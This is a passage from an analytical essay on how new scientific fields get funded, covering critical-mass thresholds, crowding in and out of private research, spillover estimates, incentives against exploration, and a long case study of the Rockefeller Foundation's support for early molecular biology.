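Kenna and Berche describe groups below this size as vulnerable to extinction, but they didn't follow groups over time to see which closed. They calculated the size above which an extra researcher adds more to a small group than to a large one. In *Academic research groups*, Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) later called the change at this point "barely noticeable" and reported that studies based on citations had found no critical mass. Good research clearly goes on in groups below this size. A field can also consist of many groups, so a threshold for a physics department wouldn't be the threshold for a branch of physics.

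The nine whole fields that Bettencourt and Kaiser studied formed connected co-authorship networks at very different sizes, but the average number of links per author at that point varied much less, from 1.65 for cosmic inflation to 4.01 for carbon nanotubes. A funder might therefore learn more from how connected researchers are than from how many there are, though a connected field can still depend entirely on one donor.

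Misjudging the threshold is expensive. Suppose each colleague in the earlier example is worth $0.05 million a year instead of $0.1 million. The threshold is then 21 researchers, and the full push costs $77 million over twenty years. A funder who had set aside $22 million would run out during the seventh year, with a third of the researchers the field needs. The funder could in principle notice sooner, because losses would shrink more slowly than expected, but in practice nobody can put a yearly dollar value on what one researcher gains from another.

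### When public money draws in private money

A related question is whether early money makes others more or less likely to pay. Economists say public research spending crowds in company spending when it leads companies to spend more, and crowds it out when it displaces what they would have spent. Either effect can also occur when a foundation pays first.

Damrich, Kealey and Ricketts (2022), in *Crowding in and crowding out within a contribution good model of research*, distinguish between using public money to assemble the critical mass that gets commercial science started and using it to expand commercial science beyond the size it would reach by itself. In their model, the public and private sectors compete for scarce scientists and business skills, and public money draws in private research under some conditions and displaces it under others. Displacement dominates when public wages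 are very high, because companies can't hire the people they need to exploit new knowledge. The same danger presumably exists in a young field, where one generously funded centre could employ most of the people who know the subject.

Part of their case is that government and business research spending in the United States have moved in opposite directions, as shares of national income, since the early 1960s. This could reflect crowding out, or each could have changed for its own reasons. The studies Fornaro reviewed, which try to isolate the effect of public support, mostly found crowding in. Earlier reviews were more cautious. In one, about 60 per cent of studies favoured crowding in. Another, covering 52 studies, rejected crowding out but found that private spending responded only weakly. Most of this research is about subsidies and tax relief for existing companies. A Brazilian programme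 is closer to field-building. From the 1970s, the government set up agricultural research centres that added work on the country's own soils and crops without displacing other institutions' work.

Crowding in can occur without a contribution good, so it isn't evidence for one in particular. *Public R&D, private R&D and growth* (Huang, Lai and Peretto, 2025) has a similar pattern in its model, where public researchers make private ones more productive but also use up labour. As public research grows, total private research first rises and then falls. Economic growth continues to rise even as private research falls, so a grant that displaces some private research may still be worth making.

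### People who benefit without contributing

The most serious objection to Kealey and Ricketts is that many people benefit from science without doing any, as patients do when they take a drug they don't understand. Kealey, who has long opposed government funding of science, accepts part of this. In Cato Unbound's *Replies on Public Goods and Crowding Out* (2013), he agreed that research can't be left solely to for-profit companies, but thought that charities and foundations could cover most of the rest. Victoria Harden objected in Cato Unbound's *Science in Both the Public and the Private Sector* (2013) that private donors could raise millions of dollars a year for AIDS, while governments could raise billions.

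Whole countries can benefit in the same way. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) studied 69 foreign economies from 1980 to 2019. They estimate that an increase in US research budgets equal to 1 per cent of the accumulated federal research stock raised productivity abroad by about 1 per cent after twelve years. The gains were concentrated outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the United States kept only about half of the total benefit from its non-defence research. One would not expect this pattern if benefits went mainly to the largest contributors, although some countries outside the OECD, notably China, do a lot of research themselves.

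The claim about insiders' skill has stronger support. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) studied established American companies between 1980 and 2015. They used changes in research budgets caused by congressional committee politics rather than by technology. Published papers alone had little effect on the companies' research. A large increase (one standard deviation) in the number of relevant doctoral theses raised company patents by about 53 per cent. A similar increase in relevant university patents reduced company patents by about 51 per cent, perhaps because start-ups used the inventions to compete.

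But these companies could get the skill by hiring people universities had trained, often with public money. Becoming an insider doesn't oblige a company to publish. Nelson had raised a similar difficulty in *A Science Funding Contrarian*, his 1997 review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book by Kealey. He wrote that large electronics companies had supported basic research while few competitors could use the results, and cut back when global competition brought more of them.

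A push also has to be larger, and costs more, when some of the value of the field's work goes to outsiders. If half the value of each colleague's work in the example goes to people outside the field, the threshold is again 21 researchers and the cost is $77 million. If nine tenths of the value goes to outsiders, the threshold is 101 researchers. A funder who added one researcher a year would pay about $1.7 billion over a century, which is effectively permanent support.

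### Which fields fit which model

The contribution-good model fits best where the main users are researchers who can earn something from what they learn. Good candidates include new laboratory techniques, the lasers that Collins studied, and technologies that several companies are developing at once. In these fields, it makes sense for funders to recruit quickly, pay for meetings and visits, and stop when companies start hiring. The public-good model fits fields that mainly serve people who will never do research or pay for it, such as the study of diseases of the poor. Funders should plan to keep funding these fields or find a government that will take over.

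A purely academic subject such as string theory fits neither model well. Nearly all its users are insiders, but they have little to sell, whereas Kealey and Ricketts assume that researchers earn their living from technology. Such a field never pays for itself in the sense of the example. It becomes secure when universities create permanent posts and public agencies accept its grant applications, so the threshold depends on their decisions as much as on the number of researchers.

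Medical fields often fit both models. Laboratory methods spread among specialists who use one another's work, while treatments benefit patients. Temporary funding may be enough to bring the specialists together, but someone has to keep paying for research on treatments that no company can sell at a profit.

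## What evidence is there that too few fields are started?

The evidence is indirect, because nobody has counted the fields that ought to exist and don't. Economists have instead measured conditions that would lead to a shortage. They have estimated how much of the value of research goes to people who didn't pay for it and how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic, and they have studied whether trying new ideas hurts scientists' careers.

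### Benefits the payer never sees

A company's research can help other companies that use similar technology, but it can also hurt competitors by taking their customers. If the harm were larger than the help, companies might do too much research rather than too little. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated the two effects by measuring how close companies were in technology, based on the classes they patented in, and how close they were as rivals, based on the industries they sold in. They used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which affected research spending for reasons that had little to do with a company's own prospects. They estimated that the economy as a whole gained at least twice as much from extra company research as the company did.

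Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2015 and 1,985 companies instead of 705. The median company's yearly sales were 2.345 times its accumulated research spending. A 1 per cent rise in a company's own research went with a 0.015 per cent rise in its sales, and a 1 per cent rise in its neighbours' research with a rise of 0.231 per cent. The return to society is therefore

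2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 per cent

The company that pays gets the gain from its own research plus the sales it takes from rivals (0.043):

2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6 per cent

An extra dollar of accumulated research adds about 58 cents a year to total output and 14 cents to the output of the company that did the research, though other companies lose roughly 10 of those 14 cents. In the 2013 paper, the figures for total and company output were 55.0 and 20.7 cents.

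This arithmetic assumes that all companies are the same size and have the same links to each other, and that the statistical associations are causal. One association looks shaky, because the apparent effect of neighbours' research on a company's stock-market value fell by two thirds when Lucking and his co-authors relied only on changes in research spending caused by tax breaks. The effect on sales, which the social return depends on, held up. The method may also count as spillovers some benefits that companies pay for, such as patent licences, in which case the company that funded the research gets part of their value back.

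The estimates for public research are higher still. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) identifies post-war changes in research funding at five US agencies that were unrelated to the state of the economy, then tracks private-sector productivity afterwards. It estimates a gross return of 140 to 210 per cent on non-defence research, but finds no measurable effect of defence research on productivity within fifteen years. It also cites a study in which small companies with federal energy grants captured only 25 to 50 per cent of the value of their own work, as measured by patents. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) estimates £5 to £20 of social value for each £1 spent.

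These numbers support Arrow's and Nelson's claim that whoever pays for research loses most of the benefit. But they come almost entirely from research in established subjects, and the company estimates may not apply to new ones. The method assigns no spillovers to a company that is alone in its patent classes, because it has no technological neighbours. Bloom and his co-authors found lower social returns for smaller companies because these tend to work in technological niches. A new field also starts as a niche. Its spillovers may really be small at first, or they may arrive decades later in ways that patent classes don't capture.

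### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A new field needs researchers, and most qualified people already work on something else. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, sometimes issues a call for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside $2 to $3 million for them. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated what scientists would accept in return for changing direction, using data on how much money each call offered, how close its topic was to each scientist's earlier work, and who applied.

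Similarity to a call mattered far more than money. The effect of being in the top 1 per cent for similarity was about a hundred times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Myers's article for a general audience, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to be willing to change their research by 30 per cent, a common size of change in the data. No common type of NIH grant is that large.

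Five such scientists would therefore need about $20 million, against a little under $7 million for the salaries of twenty postdocs and five junior faculty. The comparison is rough because the $4 million for each scientist pays for research as well as a change of topic. According to the published paper, targeted calls also seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. In an early draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were estimated to be roughly equal.

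A second, more discouraging result is that paying established scientists to work on a new topic evidently doesn't make them stay, at least at the scale of the NIH grants Myers studied. Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated NIH budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both differences faded after four to five years.

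The high price of moving scientists into new fields doesn't prove that too few fields start. Scientists who move lose years of specialised training, and the more it costs to move them, the fewer new fields are worth starting. The price would point to a shortage only if nobody paid it even when the move was worthwhile. One sign of this is that Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. His data cover scientists with careers already under way. Doctoral students have much less to give up, so funders presumably pay less to recruit them, though someone still has to supervise them.

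### Do careers in science punish exploration?

Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, describe three phases in the life of an idea. During exploration, a few scientists try the idea in different settings. Most of what they learn is negative and never reaches a journal, and few people cite the rest. If the idea works, a breakthrough follows, which produces well-known papers and attracts many new scientists. In the last phase, many scientists fill in details, taking little risk and earning steady citations. Most ideas never get past exploration, and at that stage nobody can tell which ones will.

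Their main example is PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. In 1967 biologists described a bacterium that lived in a hot spring in Yellowstone National Park, and in 1976 others isolated the enzyme that lets it copy its DNA at high temperatures. Neither paper attracted much notice. Kary Mullis invented PCR in the 1980s, but it was impractical at first because each round of heating destroyed the enzyme and someone had to add more. The enzyme from the hot-spring bacterium solved this problem because it survived the heat. CRISPR, the basis of a gene-editing method, had a similar history. It was first seen in 1987, and twenty years of obscure work followed before the breakthrough.

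Bhattacharya and Packalen argue that since the 1970s universities and funders have increasingly judged scientists by their citations. They say this rewards people who work on an idea in its later phases and gives almost nothing to those who explored it first, so fewer people explore and fewer breakthroughs follow. If they are right, an early funder has to make up for a career penalty as well as pay for the research.

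The Roots of Progress' *Stagnation, scientific incentives, and funding models* pointed out that two success stories can't show that exploration has become too rare, and called for more empirical tests. Bhattacharya and Packalen cite one such test, in which Jacob Foster and his colleagues found that innovative biomedical papers were more likely than conservative ones to have a high impact, but not by enough to make up for the risk of ending up with nothing to publish.

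Bhattacharya and Packalen's data partly contradict their model. They took 191,354 biomedical papers from 2001, dated the ideas in each by when the words for them first appeared, and marked the 20 per cent with the newest ideas as novel. Novel papers were cited more on average, not less. This may be because an idea only a few years old can already be in its breakthrough phase, so the novel group includes both explorers and the researchers who followed them. The data also leave out explorers who never published.

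Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) used a different measure, which may come closer to real exploration. They checked whether each research article from 2001 in a large database cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Highly novel papers were more likely to be among the most cited 1 per cent in the long run, but less likely to be highly cited in the first few years. They also appeared in less prestigious journals. A committee that looked at a candidate's last three years of citations would therefore undervalue this work.

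NIH funding shows a similar delay. In another study, Packalen and Bhattacharya checked which biomedical papers had NIH support. The NIH funded papers with fairly new ideas more often than papers with old ones, but it funded papers with the very newest ideas less often than papers whose ideas had matured for at least seven years. Its support for the newest ideas had also declined over time. A seven-year wait is a problem for a field that has no other funder. The study covers only published papers, so it can't show whether the NIH turned down proposals on the newest ideas or rarely received any.

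The newest test is *Academic Bubbles* (Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero, 2026), a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. In its model, researchers can either work on a field's current topic or search for a new one. Work on the current topic earns citations even if the topic turns out to be worthless, while searching earns nothing. Researchers who care enough about citations therefore keep working on a topic even after bad news about it, which delays the search for the next one.

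Abolishing the reward for citations wouldn't necessarily help. If society paid researchers only when a topic proved valuable, each would bear a large risk and could leave the effort to others. In the model, fewer would then do research, and possibly none. The best available scheme may have to pay for some work on bad topics to get any work on good ones. This is another case of the missing-critical-mass problem, in which citations bring researchers together.

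Lowery and his co-authors tested the model on 857,025 papers about human genes, published between 1980 and 2018. They judged a gene's importance from studies that scan whole genomes for variants linked to disease, since these don't depend on which genes scientists already preferred to study. Papers on the less-studied half of genes received about 0.2 fewer citations a year than papers on equally important genes in the other half. That is about 7 per cent of the average paper's 2.85 citations a year.

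They also compared genes that have a counterpart in mice, which attract more research, with genes that don't. This raised the estimated penalty to 11 citations a year, or 7 when they compared papers by the same lead scientist. Both figures are more than twice what an average paper receives in total. Having a mouse counterpart may well bring citations in other ways, so the smaller estimate of 7 per cent is easier to believe, but a penalty of that size seems too weak on its own to keep many people away from a promising gene. Senior scientists and those employed directly by the NIH did choose less crowded genes, as the model predicts for people with less to gain from citations, but they also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

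### Longer grants that forgive failure

If fear for their careers keeps scientists from exploring, safer funding should lead them to explore more. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished biologists on NIH grants. The institute funds people rather than projects, gives them years of freedom and tolerates early failure. The NIH grants were shorter, committed scientists to planned results and were hard to renew after a failure. The institute's scientists went on to publish far more highly cited papers and moved further into new topics. Bhattacharya and Packalen cite a 97 per cent increase in breakthrough papers.

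The institute also chooses people it expects to do well, and no comparison group can fully account for that judgement. Its scientists get more money and prestige as well as more time, so tolerance for failure may not explain the whole result. The study is still the best evidence that a funder's terms can affect how much scientists explore. But these scientists explored topics that were new to their own laboratories, which falls well short of starting a new field.

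### Evidence that funders like novelty too much

Some critics of science funding make the opposite complaint, that funders favour whatever is new and neglect what already works. When the US National Science Foundation phased out its support for TAIR, a database that thousands of biologists use to study the genetics of a small plant, the staff had to set up a non-profit and charge subscriptions. In 2012 Matthew Makel, Jonathan Plucker and Boyd Hegarty estimated that only about 1 per cent of papers in leading psychology journals were replications, though this reflects journals' choices as well as funders'.

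Scientists can also crowd into a topic as soon as it looks promising. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models the decision to join a race to solve a famous problem. In one example, a renowned scholar of ability 10 and a colleague of ability 5 must each spend 4 to enter. The prize, less the value of the work they would neglect, is 15, and each entrant expects a share in proportion to ability. Alone, the scholar would expect 15 − 4 = 11. If the colleague joins, the scholar expects 10 − 4 = 6 and the colleague 5 − 4 = 1. The colleague therefore joins, although the pair's total falls from 11 to 7. This is better overall only if the public gains more than 4 from having the answer sooner. In other cases, the public would gain a great deal from a faster answer, and too few people join.

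Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them and do them badly. They tested this in structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules, and found the same pattern.

Neither kind of evidence rules out a shortage of new fields. The races are for problems that everyone already knows are important, and scientists who crowd into them aren't exploring obscure ones. The neglect of databases and replications fits less well with the usual complaint, because it suggests that some funders like new things but won't keep funding them, as the physicist Mark Raizen said of foundations.

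### Fields that leave no record

High returns to research in general are only weak evidence that funders should start more fields. Suppose funders have started ten fields at a cost of $10 million each, and the fields turned out to be worth $50 million on average. The eleventh on their list might be worth $40 million, in which case they stopped too soon, or $5 million, because they had already picked the good ones. The returns on the first ten would be the same in both cases, and the eleventh has no papers, prizes or patents to study.

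It is hard to tell what a grant changed, even for research that did happen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda*, written after a workshop in February 2026, says that evaluators rarely, if ever, rigorously establish what would have happened without a particular funding decision. Judging whether a field is missing depends entirely on this kind of counterfactual.

Genes are a partial exception, because the genome lists them all, including those that nobody studies. Lowery and his co-authors could therefore see that many genes linked to disease get little attention. Diseases are another, and Coburn notes in *Why researchers change direction* that some receive more research money than others relative to the harm they do. But a neglected gene or disease is a gap within medicine, which already has departments and journals. No comparable list of possible fields exists, and someone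 who could write a good one would have done much of an early funder's work.

### How to find out

A group of funders could start by writing such a list. They would ask researchers to propose topics that have no meetings, posts or grants of their own, and have a panel remove the hopeless ones. They would then draw lots to decide which of the rest to fund, and follow all of them, funded or not, for about fifteen years. This would create a record of the unfunded topics, which usually leave none. Brookings (2023) published a proposal for the NIH to run more experiments on its own funding and to appoint a chief economist to connect it with people who know how to run them.

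The number of topics needed to detect an effect of funding depends on how large the effect is. Suppose 10 per cent of unfunded topics grow into fields and funding raises this to 30 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, funders would need about 62 funded topics and 62 unfunded ones. At $3 million per funded topic, the upper end of what the NIH sets aside for a targeted call, the funding would cost $186 million. If funding raised the rate only to 20 per cent, they would need about 200 topics in each group and $600 million.

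This experiment would show whether early money creates fields, but not whether too few exist. To test that, funders would also have to spend the same amount on extra, randomly chosen grants in established subjects and compare the results. The comparison would be difficult because citation counts would favour the older subjects, and fifteen years might be too soon to judge something like PCR. Funders would also have to keep the list of topics private, since publishing it would alert other funders and affect what happened to the unfunded topics.

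A cheaper study could use records that agencies already have. Officials at an agency like the NIH propose more targeted calls than they have money for, so some topics narrowly miss out. Researchers could compare what became of those topics and the funded ones, much as Myers compared winning and losing applicants. The study would still leave out topics that no one at the agency had thought of.

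## Did the Rockefeller Foundation create molecular biology?

Without experiments of this kind, advocates of early funding have to rely on history, and molecular biology is one of their favourite examples. Molecular biologists explain living things by the behaviour of molecules such as DNA and proteins. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation establishes molecular biology* credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field of science". Eric Gilliam, who writes the research-history newsletter FreakTakes, argued in May 2026 that Warren Weaver, the officer in charge, was the best scientific philanthropist of all time and that today's new foundations should copy him. Historians have debated such claims since 1982.

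### How Weaver got the job

Until the late 1920s, the Rockefeller charities mostly paid for buildings and endowments at a few strong universities. *The Management of Science* (Kohler, 1976), a history based on the foundation's archives, reports that the charities' leaders thought of grants to individual scientists as academic charity, and that the trustees feared being accused of telling scientists what to study. By the mid-1920s, American universities had outgrown the foundation's fixed endowment, and money spread across all of science no longer made much difference. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, John D. Rockefeller's chief counsel, reorganised the charities into a single foundation that would concentrate on research.

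The new natural sciences division lacked clear direction at first. Between 1929 and 1932 it spent $11.9 million, of which only $368,000, or 3 per cent, went to individual research grants. In 1930 the foundation hired a plant physiologist, Herman Spoehr, to run the division. He wanted to study the science behind forestry and agriculture, but resigned within a year. The foundation's president, Max Mason, then turned to Weaver, a mathematician who had been his student and co-author at the University of Wisconsin.

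Weaver told the trustees that the most striking progress in science would soon come in biology, and that they should pay to bring the methods and machines of physics to it. He also said he wasn't the man to run such a programme, because he had no training in biology, but they hired him anyway. When he started in 1932, he had about $2 million a year, a little under $50 million at today's prices. Rees (1987), in *Warren Weaver*, calls this a large percentage of all the money available for research in the United States.

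Kohler concludes that the choice of field depended largely on who happened to get the job. If Spoehr had stayed, the money might have gone to forestry. Weaver's idea wasn't original, since geneticists, embryologists and several famous physicists were already saying that physics and chemistry would transform biology. His first plan, in the autumn of 1932, covered nearly all the natural sciences, including the earth, the atmosphere and the theory of probability. Mason cut most of it, and the trustees dropped earth science in 1934. Between 1929 and 1933 the Depression cut the yield on the foundation's investments by more than a third, to 4.21 per cent of their book value. Kohler thinks the shortage helped Weaver by forcing him to give up diversions.

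The programme nearly ended in 1934, when the trustees reviewed everything the foundation did. One trustee wanted to spend a large part of the money on studying crime. Simon Flexner, who directed the separate Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, argued that a plan like Weaver's would tempt scientists into subjects for the sake of the grants. He also thought it odd for mathematicians and physicists to direct research in biology. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's medical school, liked the idea but expected decades of slow work before it produced results. Fosdick, who ran the review, kept the programme but told Weaver to choose projects more sceptically. He accepted part of Flexner's point, writing that if a foundation announces an interest in a subject, plenty of institutions "will develop a zeal" for it.

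### What the money bought

Weaver typically gave a team about $6,700 a year for three years (roughly $160,000 a year in today's dollars) to apply a physical technique to a biological problem. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects: 16 in biochemistry and biophysics, 10 in physiology and embryology, 6 in genetics, and 7 on hormones and nutrition.

Many of the grants paid for instruments or for learning to use them. In Uppsala, the foundation funded The Svedberg's development of the ultracentrifuge, which spins a solution so fast that large molecules sink at a speed that reveals their size. It later paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. Harold Urey and his colleagues at Columbia University used heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms they could follow through the body. In Copenhagen, Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh used radioactive atoms in a similar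 way. William Astbury used X-rays to study the shapes of very large molecules. The Rockefeller Archive Center also lists, among the work the foundation funded, Linus Pauling's research on chemical bonds and that of George Beadle and Edward Tatum, who showed how genes control the chemistry of cells.

At first only a few laboratories had each instrument. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* (Rheinberger, 2012) places the ultracentrifuge in Uppsala, protein crystallography in Cambridge and at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and electron microscopy at the laboratories of RCA, an American electronics company. The people who built the machines were the ones who knew how to run them, so anyone who wanted to learn had to travel. Forty years later, the laser builders whom Harry Collins interviewed had to do the same. The foundation also paid for this travel, through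 fellowships that sent young Europeans to leading laboratories for a year, and it sponsored workshops and conferences. The instruments didn't become standard equipment until the late 1950s.

In 1938 the foundation's annual report opened its science section with sixteen pages headed "Molecular Biology", probably the first use of the term. Weaver, who coined it, seems to have forgotten this. In a letter to Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, Weaver (1965) wrote that he didn't know when the phrase was first used, but couldn't believe it was as late as 1952. In 1970 he published an article claiming the term as his own.

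It is harder to say how much the foundation spent on the field. Gilliam says about 80 per cent of the division's budget went into it for roughly two decades. Weaver put the total for his experimental biology programme at about $90 million between 1932 and 1959. The two figures are consistent only if the budget grew a lot, because 80 per cent of $2 million a year is about $30 million over the nineteen years from 1933 to 1951. Much of the $90 million must therefore have come late, when the field was no longer new. Spending started small, since at the usual rate the 39 projects of 1934 would have cost about $260,000 a year.

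The 80 per cent also seems to cover the whole experimental biology programme, including work that few people would now call molecular biology. Only 22 of the 39 early projects were in biochemistry, biophysics or genetics. Others dealt with vitamins or sex hormones, and some money went to studies of a faint radiation that dividing cells supposedly gave off. Scientists had given up on the radiation by the end of the 1930s, after many attempts to confirm it.

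In 1936 Weaver wrote that a considerable part of his grants had added to the quantity of research without changing its nature or quality. But he thought some work, including Pauling's, Astbury's and the Copenhagen group's, would not have happened without the programme. He was reporting on his own performance, so the first statement is easier to trust than the second.

### Leaving the field

By the early 1950s, government and industry were funding molecular biology on a larger scale, and Weaver urged the Rockefeller Foundation to move on. The foundation dates the end of its 18-year initiative to 1951. The division turned to agriculture, and its crop research grew into the Green Revolution, which greatly raised harvests in poor countries. Under the contribution-good model, a funder should pay until a field can support itself and then leave, as the foundation did.

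But the foundation continued some of its support into the late 1950s. Weaver's total includes grants up to 1959. A Dutch group that studied photosynthesis kept its funding until 1957, and the foundation was buying equipment for the Pasteur Institute in Paris in the mid-1950s. In 1948 the physicist Leo Szilard was still wondering whether the field was too young to risk joining, which suggests that fifteen years of support had not been excessive.

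The exit can also be seen as a loss of position. *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy* (Abir-Am, 2010) describes how the foundation went from "solitary splendor" between the wars to a "me too" agenda in the 1950s. US government spending on medical research grew extremely fast in that decade, according to *Quality of life returns from basic research*, and a foundation with a fixed endowment couldn't keep up. Both accounts may be true, since a funder has most reason to leave when its money no longer makes much difference.

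### Fifteen laureates out of eighteen

To support his case, Gilliam writes that 18 Nobel Prizes had gone to molecular biology by 1965, 15 of them to people the foundation had funded. The figure comes from a count Beadle made in the late 1960s. According to Rees, Beadle counted laureates from 1954 to 1965 rather than prizes, which matters a little because winners often share a prize, as three French biologists did in 1965. Beadle also had to decide who counted as a molecular biologist, and he had won a Nobel Prize and received Rockefeller money himself.

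Suppose, though, that the count is right. What it means depends on how many other good scientists the foundation was funding. Let f be the fraction of all the scientists with a realistic chance of a prize who had Rockefeller money. The prize rate among those with funding is then proportional to 15/f, and the rate among those without it to 3/(1 − f), so the funded scientists were

5(1 − f)/f

times as likely to win. If the foundation funded half of the serious contenders, its scientists did five times as well as the others. If it funded 80 per cent of them, they did 1.25 times as well, and a difference of one or two laureates would wipe out the gap.

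Nobody has measured f, but it was probably high. Weaver looked for able people in eight disciplines on two continents, and scientists had few other sources of money in the 1930s. The Rockefeller charities also routinely backed eminent scientists. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller's Other Pipeline* lists Nobel laureates from across medicine, including Otto Warburg. The foundation paid to set up an institute for him in 1930, a year before his Nobel Prize, and Weaver's division later supported him too.

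Weaver thought the timing mattered most, because the 15 laureates had received their first help, on average, more than nineteen years before the prize. This rules out the possibility that the foundation waited for scientists to become famous. But it is evidence that the officers picked people well, not that their grants made those people succeed. Pauling, who won the chemistry prize in 1954, already had a Rockefeller grant in 1930, before Weaver arrived. Comparing the laureates with scientists whom Weaver considered and turned down would be a much better test of whether the grants helped.

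Some recipients described what the money had changed. Max Delbrück, a physicist who became a founder of bacterial genetics, wrote to Weaver in 1967 that without the foundation's support from 1937 to the mid-1940s he "would hardly have been able" to make his contributions to biology. His letter is more useful evidence of the money's effect than the Nobel count, although it is one man's recollection in a friendly letter.

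Gilliam argues that Weaver's success wasn't just luck, because he repeated it with the Green Revolution and also spotted the importance of computers. But Weaver had less success with machine translation. His 1949 memorandum gave the field its original stimulus, and researchers in several countries took it up, with some Rockefeller money and much more from governments. In the mid-1960s an expert report judged that machine translation would be unproductive for the foreseeable future, and the US government moved its support to linguistics. Machine translation eventually worked, but the early funding hadn't produced a field that could survive the loss of US government support.

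### Who else was paying

Between 1907 and 1945, private foundations were the main source of money for biological research in the United States and allied countries, according to work by Susan Wright summarised in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011). Weaver therefore had only a few rivals in the 1930s. The Guggenheim Foundation paid for Salvador Luria, Delbrück's close collaborator, to work in America. Companies such as RCA built instruments. In Britain, Walter Fletcher of the government's Medical Research Council was a research manager much like Weaver. After the war, the council ran the Cambridge unit where Crick and James Watson worked out the structure of DNA in 1953.

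Flexner's institute may have been the most important. It gave its department heads complete freedom, the opposite of Weaver's approach. In *Molecules, Cells, and Life*, the historian Lily Kay credits Flexner with a pivotal role in shaping American biophysics and biochemistry. Oswald Avery worked at the institute, and in 1944 he and his colleagues published evidence that genes are made of DNA. The institute, now Rockefeller University, says this finding "launched the era of molecular biology" (Rockefeller University 2000). Its money came from the Rockefeller family fortune but not from Weaver's programme.

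Many founders of molecular biology had left Europe as the Nazis and other fascist governments took power. The foundation helped many refugee scientists settle, but it didn't cause the exodus, and no funder could have recruited these people on purpose.

Van Potter, a cancer researcher in Wisconsin, credited later funding. He told Weaver that the modern era "did not begin until 1944 and not really until 1950", and he thought the field had grown out of money for cancer research and money freed from the fight against polio. In the 1965 letter, Weaver asked Crick for his opinion and said that Potter overlooked the movement of the 1930s and the work done outside the United States, especially in England. Weaver thought molecular biology became visible as a discipline in the mid-1930s and grew rapidly in the late 1940s and early 1950s. The two accounts are compatible if Weaver's money started the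 work and the disease charities and governments expanded it.

### The historians' dispute

Kohler was more interested in the job Weaver invented than in whether he created a field. Earlier foundation officers gave money to good institutions and let them choose what to do with it. Weaver chose an area, looked for weak points in it and found people to work on them, though he left the research to the scientists. Kohler called him a "manager of science". He believed the programme had changed biochemistry in particular, because most of the grantees were chemists, physicists, physiologists and others from outside the field. Their students knew how to use isotopes and ultracentrifuges.

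Kay argued in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) that scientists and their sponsors steered biology towards a vision of society that they shared. Weaver's appeals to the trustees contain plenty of evidence for this. In 1934 he asked whether genetics might let people "breed, in the future, superior men", and whether science could "rationalize human behavior". Such talk faded later in the decade, and by 1938 Weaver had handed hormones and sex research to the medical division and was concentrating on chemistry. The social aims clearly helped him get the money, but it is less clear that they determined which experiments Svedberg or Beadle did.

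Pnina Abir-Am made the most direct attack on the claim that the foundation created molecular biology in 1982. She accepted that the foundation had sped up the use of physical methods in biology, a process she called the colonisation of biology by physics. But she argued that molecular biology became a discipline only in the 1960s, out of a different relationship between science and the state, and that the foundation's contribution to it was more apparent than real.

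Four historians published replies, two of which García Deister describes. Edward Yoxen argued that the foundation had done more than move equipment between departments. By choosing the problems, organisms and methods, it had changed what biologists accepted as an explanation. John Fuerst similarly argued that physics had given the new field its questions as well as its tools. Abir-Am answered that they were mistaking the officers' philosophy for their policy. In her view, an investment strategy for transferring techniques guided the grants.

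García Deister takes Abir-Am's side and goes further. Historians often present gene regulation, the switching on and off of genes, as one of the great problems that molecular biology set out to solve, but nobody had set this problem for François Jacob and Jacques Monod, who published the classic solution in 1961. They proposed that a protein sits on a bacterium's DNA and blocks a group of genes until the sugar those genes help to digest appears and disables the protein. Jacob was studying viruses that hide inside bacteria, and Monod, on another floor of the Pasteur Institute, was studying how bacteria start making an enzyme. They noticed that their results looked alike. Gene regulation wasn't among the central problems of biology in the $6 million, fifteen-year plan that Pauling had sent to the foundation in 1945, and the foundation's contribution to Monod's laboratory was apparatus.

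This is good evidence that the foundation didn't plan that discovery. We can conclude less from it about the 1930s, when Weaver was choosing subjects, or about proteins, which Pauling's plan did emphasise. The image of colonisation is also questionable, because in the foundation's projects on spectroscopy, the use of light to identify chemicals, work stalled whenever no active biologist took part.

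Much of the disagreement is about how to define molecular biology. In 1965 Weaver defined it as the use of physical techniques on basic biological problems. By that definition the field existed in the 1930s and the Rockefeller Foundation was its main patron. Others, including Potter's critic Fred Hahn, limited it to the molecular basis of heredity, which puts its beginning later and gives more credit to Avery, Cambridge and Paris. *“Molecular Biology”—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?*, a 2023 paper, concludes that the field has no single origin.

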